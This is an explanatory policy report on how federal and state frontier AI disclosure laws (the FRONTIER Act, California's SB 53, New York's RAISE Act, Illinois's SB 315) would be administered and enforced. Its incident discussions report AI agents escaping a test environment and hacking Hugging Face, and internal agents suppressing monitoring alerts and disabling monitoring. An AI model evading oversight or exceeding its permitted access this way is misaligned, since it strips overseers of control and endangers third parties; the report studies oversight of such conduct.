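# Running and Enforcing a Federal Disclosure Standard for Frontier AI

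## What would a national frontier AI disclosure standard require?

A frontier AI disclosure standard is a law that requires the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models to tell the government, and in part the public, how they look for the gravest dangers in those models and what they do about them. Unlike a licensing regime, it does not require a company to get official permission before releasing a product. Members of Congress proposed several sets of national rules in 2026, some of which would displace the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. None of these proposals has become law as of December 2026. Once such a law passes, somebody has to decide what counts as an adequate safety plan, notice when a report fails to arrive, judge whether the report is true, and take the company to court if it isn't.

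### Which models, which companies

Lawmakers usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and a data center running 20,000 such chips at full speed would need about two months.

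The sponsors use computing power as a proxy for "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human meaningfully oversees. Nobody can measure that risk before a model exists, but a developer knows how much computing a training run will take, because it has to buy or rent the machines, so it can work out in advance whether the law will apply. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gave that as the purpose of the same 10^26 threshold in a separate bill, which would have set up a testing program at the Department of Energy.

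The number of training operations will become a less accurate stand-in for capability, though. As training methods improve, developers may reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, and a dangerous model could then fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's regime would be run by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. That limit makes sense if the main fear is that cheap computing will bring harmless models under the law, but only Congress could lower the threshold to cover dangerous models that fall below it.

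The bill also sets revenue and spending thresholds. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Duties increase with each tier. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to spending limits the burden to a handful of companies and spares startups.

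### The four disclosures

A national standard would rely mainly on four kinds of document. The table gives the filing terms in the FRONTIER Act; other laws set their own deadlines and lists.

| Disclosure | Who files | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Within a year of enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later; yearly review | The public, after redactions |
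| Transparency report | All frontier developers | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, after redactions |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The Under Secretary and any state attorney general who opts in |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | The Under Secretary and any state attorney general who opts in |

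The frontier AI framework is the developer's standing safety plan. A company might write that it will treat a model as dangerous once the model can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, test for this ability before every release, and withhold any model that has it until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. Under the bill, a large developer must also comply with its own framework, so breaking a promise in it is a violation. But the company chooses the promises, and it can make them vague enough to keep easily.

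A transparency report covers one model at the time of its release. It lists the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It also describes which assessments of catastrophic risk the developer ran under its framework, what they found, and how much outsiders were involved. For example, a report might state that a new model writes code and text in 40 languages, that the developer tested it for help with cyberattacks, that it stayed below the framework's threshold, and that an outside laboratory ran a third of the tests.

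The FRONTIER Act requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents": theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk. A company that confirms an intruder has copied its model's weights has 72 hours to file a report. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

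The last document would be a confidential summary, sent to the government, of the catastrophic risks created by a developer's internal use of its models. It is needed because developers use models before releasing them and never release some of them, and a model that stays inside the company does not trigger a transparency report, however capable it is. In the summary, a developer might report that an unreleased model writes much of the company's software and has access to the computers used to train its successors, and explain why the security team judges the model unable to disable the monitoring on those computers.

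### Six jobs for the administrator

Whoever runs the standard has to write the detailed rules, register the developers, receive the reports, check them, penalize violations, and keep Congress and the public informed. Disclosure can fail at any of these steps, often without anyone breaking the law.

Rules come first because statutes leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as an incident, but its sponsors don't define the term. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, a Reuters account in Hindustan Times, says that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. Had the bill been in force, one company's lawyers could have called such an episode loss of control, while another's could have called it a badly configured test. Without a rule, both could be acting in good faith, and the government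 would get only one of the two reports it should have had. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers would have to publish theirs within a year of enactment. If the rules weren't ready by then, companies would have to write their frameworks with only the statute's general headings to guide them.

An administrator also has to know which companies must report to it. The number of operations used in training is recorded in the developer's own files, so outsiders can't tell a company that crossed the threshold without reporting it from one that never crossed it. The FRONTIER Act's register would list only large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model would still have to file transparency and incident reports, but the Under Secretary would have no list showing that its reports were missing.

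The agency receiving these reports needs a secure channel and staff who can tell from a technical account that an incident is urgent. Developers will describe stolen weights and unrepaired weaknesses in the reports, which makes the collection itself worth stealing. Developers who distrust the channel also have a reason to write as little as the form allows. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must review every report from a developer and limit access to staff who need it. An agency with too few qualified readers could formally meet the review requirement and still learn of a serious incident weeks late.

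A company can complete every section of a transparency report and still give false information, by mistake or on purpose. To catch this, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors rely mostly on outside checkers. A compliance audit establishes whether a large developer follows its own framework. For very large developers, a government-licensed private body called an independent verification organization (IVO) would also judge whether the developer's measures are adequate to the risk. But Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology.

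The office that finds a violation may not have the power to sue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Under Secretary could only hand over the evidence. If the Justice Department had other priorities and no state sued, disclosure would be voluntary in practice.

Finally, Congress and the public need enough information to judge whether the rest of the standard is working. The Under Secretary's annual report, first due in January 2028, would contain anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, for good security reasons. But a reader who sees only two incidents in a year can't tell whether little went wrong or developers stopped reporting.

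All of this matters more if the federal administrator has no state counterparts. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been among the most disputed parts of the debate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a clause that would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Supporters want companies to face one national standard, but broad preemption would reduce redundancy. Today a developer that ignores one state's officials may still have to answer to another's. Afterward, if the federal office were short of staff or unwilling to act, there might be no other office with rules of its own. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal act, but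 they would be enforcing federal rules and relying on what the federal office had collected. Trahan has been reworking the bill to displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The federal position in December 2026

President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. Two voluntary arrangements have replaced it.

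The first is Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (AGORA, 2026). It covers cybersecurity but not pathogens or chemical weapons. Trump directed several agencies to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". That threshold is based on measured ability, which is a better guide to danger than the computing power used in the FRONTIER Act. But a developer can't tell from its own records whether a model meets it, and the public can't tell at all.

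Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will see it early. In the order's text, the 30 days run before release to those partners. Law firms often describe them as running before public release, which may come much later. A previous draft allowed 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

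A developer that declines faces no penalty. It forgoes an official answer about its model and a joint say in choosing the partners, but it may still release the model. Trump's order expressly rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The White House went further in a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, saying that it was not conducting oversight of AI models at all and would regard doing so as government overreach. This kind of access is also quite different from disclosure, because officials may learn a lot about a model's hacking skills while the public learns nothing. Outsiders still did not have the terms of the framework itself on 9 September, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump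 to publish it.

The second arrangement is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company agrees to run internal controls on its models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team confirm that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method. The auditors report to the board committee, and the passages The Western Journal quotes contain no promise to publish anything or report anything to the government.

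Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. A signatory that drops out or hires a lenient auditor risks embarrassment and political displeasure but not a fine. Companies that did not sign took on no commitments. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported. Of the six jobs, the Accord leaves two to the companies, writing the rules and choosing the checkers, and assigns the other four to no one.

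The administration has since added deadlines. After its AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines will be the first public test of the Accord, but they will only test whether the companies have put these arrangements in place. The companies could still keep private whether an auditor found anything wrong.

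Binding rules so far exist only in bills. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. On 10 November Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and generally to carry out its recommendations before deployment. This is closer to preclearance than to disclosure. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues note that he had not signed on to the changes.

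## How do California, New York and Illinois run their own laws?

Three states have enacted disclosure laws for frontier AI, and only California's has been in force long enough to have a record. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays some of its main duties until 2028. All three laws use the 10^26 threshold and put heavier duties on "large" developers, which they define as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

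### A report's path through California's system

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer publishes its frontier AI framework and transparency reports on its own website and doesn't have to send them to any official. It sends incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, in confidence, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

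Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that a model it uses internally has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company must report this within 15 days, by 16 March. It must give the incident's date, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The company files the report through a secure portal that members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

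Cal OES must review the developer's report. It may then send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it must also produce a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The act doesn't let Cal OES question the developer, demand a document, inspect a model or impose a fine. If the short and plain statement has too little detail to be useful, the developer may file an amended version, but Cal OES can't require one.

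The summaries of internal-use risk get even less scrutiny. A large developer must send one every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule it chooses, and Cal OES must restrict who sees it. But the duty to review covers only incident reports, so officials could comply with the act without reading the summaries. The clause on passing documents to other bodies doesn't mention the summaries either.

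Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies only to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a materially false statement, or fail to follow their own framework. Smaller companies with frontier models must also report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

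No formal procedure connects Cal OES and the Attorney General. Cal OES doesn't have to refer suspected violations to him, and legislators set no deadline or trigger for referrals. But the Attorney General can start without one. Employees who work on the most serious risks may report directly to his office, with protection against retaliation, and he has investigative powers that don't depend on SB 53.

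The act itself appropriates no money for this work, and Cal OES's page on the portal gives no staff or budget figures. The office may have added the work to its existing cybersecurity staff's duties, but that is a guess.

### The record since January 2026

The public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported to Cal OES. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027.

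The number may well be very low, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to tell Cal OES until someone was injured or killed. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of the theft itself.

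This gap became obvious in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack caused no publicly known injuries. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

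A later disclosure is harder to classify. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it does. If OpenAI decided that its agents did not meet this standard, Cal OES would have received nothing to review.

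The first public allegation of a violation concerned a commitment in OpenAI's own framework. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the framework's "high" cybersecurity category. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had found no such autonomy when it tested the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

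OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

Disclosure partly worked here, since outsiders compared two published documents and raised a specific objection within about a week of the release. But they got no official answer. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no SB 53 case over the model appears to have followed. Cal OES had no role, since developers don't file their frameworks with it and it has no authority to interpret them.

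The merits of the dispute depend on how a court would read an unclear promise. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover breaking a framework, so an honest misreading might not protect OpenAI. Still, the act does little to prevent vague promises. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

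Attorney General Rob Bonta took up the Hugging Face attack much more visibly. He announced a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company, alongside general monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California law. He filed suit on 16 November.

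California Attorney General Rob Bonta built his case against OpenAI on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, which are older and much broader than SB 53. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those two laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices at issue, the Associated Press reported. SB 53 offers only a capped penalty. It could still come up in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other statutes.

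OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The dispute over information matters most for a disclosure regime. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The complaint, as quoted in the article, describes the company's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, even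 with subpoena power, which Cal OES doesn't have, Bonta still lacked basic facts roughly seven weeks after the September subpoena.

### Does it make sense to separate intake from enforcement?

There is a reasonable case for sending reports to an emergency office. Cal OES runs a cybersecurity center, so it has some experience handling sensitive technical information, and it can alert other agencies quickly. But California doesn't take full advantage of this. The 15-day reporting deadline is too long for an emergency. When an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours, but that may be the local police rather than Cal OES.

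A second argument is that companies will write more candidly to an office that can't punish them. That candor would be especially valuable for near misses that no outsider would discover. But California only weakly separates reporting from enforcement. Cal OES may pass incident reports to other state agencies, and the Attorney General can evidently hold them too, since the act lists him among those who may send them onward. Nothing in the act prevents him from using a report against the company that filed it, so a careful lawyer would draft every report assuming he will read it.

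Expertise is a bigger worry. Cybersecurity staff can probably make sense of a report about stolen weights, but they are less likely to be able to judge a claim that a model can't help someone make a pathogen, or that an internal agent couldn't defeat the company's monitoring. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to hire or consult people who can judge such claims. The California Department of Technology will advise the Legislature every year on which models and companies the law should cover, but it has no role in reading reports.

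The most serious weakness is that nobody has to compare what a developer tells the state with what it tells the public. A company could publish a transparency report stating that its models have shown no sign of evading oversight, and in the same week file a confidential summary describing an agent that switched off a monitor. Cal OES would hold the summary, but the public would not see it. The contradiction might prove a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, but Cal OES has no duty to look for it. The Midas Project could do this kind of checking only because both documents it compared were public.

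Cal OES could collect reports and leave lawsuits to the Attorney General without this problem if it also had to read the public documents, ask follow-up questions and refer discrepancies. It would need staff and legal powers to do that.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. They made more changes to how the law is administered.

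| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office itself for registration failures | Attorney General; the agency itself for registration failures |
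| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
| Audit duty | None in SB 53 | None | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures |

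Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act puts a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives this office a source of funding and a general power to write rules, both of which Cal OES lacks under SB 53. Large developers must each pay a proportional share of the office's operating costs, so it doesn't depend on the legislature for annual funding.

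Registration also gives New York a list of whom to expect reports from. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and three contact people and must be renewed at least every two years. The office doesn't have to approve any model, so registration isn't a safety license. The office will publish the names of companies that have filed, which makes it easier to notice who hasn't. After notice and a hearing, it can itself fine a company $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, a very small sum for a large developer. More serious violations still go to the Attorney General, with whom the office must at least consider sharing incident reports and internal-use summaries.

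The office's rulemaking power may matter more than the fines. The office may require developers to send it their frameworks and to provide further information after an incident. Legislators also let it add reporting duties that promote safety and transparency, so it might be able to require reports of events like the Hugging Face attack, which fall outside the definition that New York borrowed from California. A developer could challenge such a rule as going beyond the act.

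New York's office also has slightly more basis for objecting to a vague framework, because New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and California doesn't. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless calls the two states' framework requirements identical. New York would have to go further to set a minimum level of safety. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May that would direct the office to set minimum standards for frameworks, and LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows it still in committee.

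Like California, Illinois gives the job to an emergency agency, but it removes the uncertain hand-off to the Attorney General by requiring developers to send incident reports to both at the same time. Both must review the reports. Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the law and require them to register every year. Employees who report concerns to either body are protected from retaliation, whereas the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

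The main innovation in Illinois's law, SB 315, is the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first U.S. law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. A company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

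The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework and not making false statements about it. This should fill much of the gap in California, because the auditor will have to check public claims against internal records. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

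The audit checks only whether a company keeps its own promises, so a company with weak promises could pass easily. The developer may insist that auditors work on its premises and take no notes away. Officials who ask for the report may get a redacted version, which could leave them with the auditor's conclusion but not the evidence for it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement with well-known problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, so the largest companies evidently find it acceptable.

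None of this has been tested in practice. New York's office has not yet received its first mandatory report, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Neither state broadened the narrow definition of an incident in its statute, so the shorter deadlines will help only with events serious enough to meet that definition.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. The federal document must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare to Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as complying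 with the state's incident-reporting section for as long as it follows that standard.

The substitution doesn't affect a developer's duty to publish a framework and transparency reports, or to send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk. A company that fails to meet the designated federal standard also violates SB 53, so California's Attorney General could still sue over a missed federal report. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

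But the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer could report an incident only to the federal government, and Cal OES might never learn of it. The Attorney General could then sue over the missing report but would have no easy way of knowing it was missing. New York dealt with this by requiring developers who use its version of the substitute to send its office copies of their federal incident reports at the same time. Illinois has no such rule, and its substitute is much broader than the other two because it can replace compliance with the entire act. But Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

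The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline and wider list of incidents would probably satisfy California's test, but the preemption clause in the bill as introduced would displace the state's reporting rules anyway. A federal law without such a clause would let each state decide whether the federal system was good enough to rely on, and reverse that decision later.

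## How would the FRONTIER Act divide the work?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the leading proposal for replacing the state systems with a federal one. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, register developers and receive their reports. The Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in would bring lawsuits. Private auditors would check the companies' conduct. Only the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop using a dangerous model.

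### What each tier must publish and file

The version of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sorts companies into three tiers. Companies in each tier have that tier's duties and those of any tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | What it must publish | What it must send to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Incident reports; unredacted copies of anything published with redactions |
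| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending across 36 months | A frontier AI framework; reasons for any material change to it, within 30 days; a summary and redacted copy of a yearly compliance audit | A yearly registration statement and fee; summaries of internal-use risk; the redacted audit report |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending across 36 months | A summary and redacted copy of each IVO assessment | A response to each assessment, within 30 days |

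The revenue figures are three-year totals, so the large tier's test comes to less than $17 million a year, and the spending test mostly determines which developers count as large. The state laws use annual revenue instead. A startup that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California. A software company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had trained one frontier model and spent $300 million on AI over three years would be large in California but not under the federal bill. If the federal law displaced California's, the software company would no longer have to publish a framework.

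A company has to meet both tests to count as large, which leaves a gap. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and has no affiliate with revenue would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent. If it also released no models to outsiders, it would never have to produce a transparency report, because only such a release triggers one. It would have to report to the government only after a critical safety incident.

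The bill bans knowingly false statements in transparency reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It has no such ban for incident reports or internal-use summaries, although general federal law makes it a crime to lie to an agency.

### The Under Secretary's job and its limits

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, so the official would probably have little independence from the Secretary. The Under Secretary would write rules, handle reports, and license the independent verification organizations (IVOs), and could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a serious incident. But the Under Secretary could not fine a company or halt a model.

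Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary and to any state attorney general who opts in. The bill doesn't send them to the U.S. Attorney General, even though the U.S. Attorney General's lawsuits take priority over the states'. It also sets no procedure for the Under Secretary to refer a suspected violation. Because the Under Secretary must restrict the reports to people with a specific need to know, Justice Department lawyers might have to ask for a report without knowing that it exists. The link between Cal OES and California's Attorney General is weak in much the same way.

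The public would see even less. After an AI system escaped its developer's testing environment, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said the incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, officials would hear of such an escape within days, but unless somebody chose to disclose it, the public would see it only as part of an anonymized total in the Under Secretary's annual report.

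The office would also lack a secure source of money. Large developers would pay fees, but these would cover only the cost of registration, not the cost of reading incident reports or examining IVOs' license applications. The bill authorizes no particular sum for that other work, so the office would depend on whatever Congress chose to appropriate. New York and Illinois, by contrast, will charge large developers for the cost of administering the states' entire laws.

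### Six months to write the rules

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations. One would set minimum requirements for frameworks, another would govern the licensing and oversight of IVOs, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require a new disclosure. All three would have to go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its final choices. In the same 180 days, the office would have to set up confidential channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. This schedule would be hard for an established agency, and the new office would first have to hire its staff.

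The framework rules could do the most good. They must address nine topics, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights, and the Under Secretary could use them to rule out the vague promises that California's law allows. It's less clear whether the rules could set a minimum level of safety. The bill requires a developer to publish information about how it identifies its risk thresholds, but doesn't specify what they should be. A developer might accept a rule that required more detail but challenge one that set a limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", which would help the developer's case.

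Narrow authority could also complicate incident reporting. The Under Secretary may add to the information a report must contain, but no clause clearly lets the office define terms such as "loss of control". If courts read the bill strictly, judges would have to decide case by case what counts as an incident.

The criteria for what counts as a substantial modification matter because developers update their models often. If nearly every update counts, companies will publish many almost identical reports, but if almost none does, a model could change a great deal after its only transparency report.

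The Under Secretary would also review the computing, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The bill requires this review to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the thresholds can only go up.

If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the regulations and reporting channels would be due by 28 August. Companies that already qualified as large would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a framework, register and hire a compliance auditor. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on a client, so slow licensing could postpone that duty indefinitely.

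The clause displacing state law, however, has no start date, which suggests that it would take effect on signing. California might then be unable to enforce its framework requirement for up to a year before the federal one applied. A state could argue that the clause bars only "new" obligations and so doesn't affect its existing ones, but the sponsors name the existing state laws as targets. Companies would probably leave their current frameworks online, but they might face no penalty under either law for violating them.

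### How an emergency order would work

The bill would go beyond disclosure by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

An IVO might conclude, for example, that a model inside a very large developer can escape its test environment and attack power companies, and that the danger is imminent. The IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. If the Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent, the Secretary can issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the company its chance promptly afterward.

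The Secretary serves the order on 1 June, and it takes effect at once. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs.

The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on 11 June, the Secretary must hold the hearing and reach a decision by 11 July, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 16 July, 45 days after the company received it. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order before then, which leaves five days if the hearing decision comes on 11 July.

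This timetable could defeat the order's purpose. If the hearing decision came late, the provisional order would expire, and the Secretary could not replace it with a final order. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts, so the company could resume using a model that was as dangerous as before.

If the Secretary issues a final order on 14 July, it lasts 90 days, until 12 October. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time but must make a new finding for each renewal. The company can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

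The company could not ask a judge to review a provisional order until there was a final one, unless it argued that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. It could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. To win, it would have to show that the Secretary's decision was arbitrary or unlawful, which is hard to do, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. A company could therefore lose the use of its most valuable model for about six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence. In return, the bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

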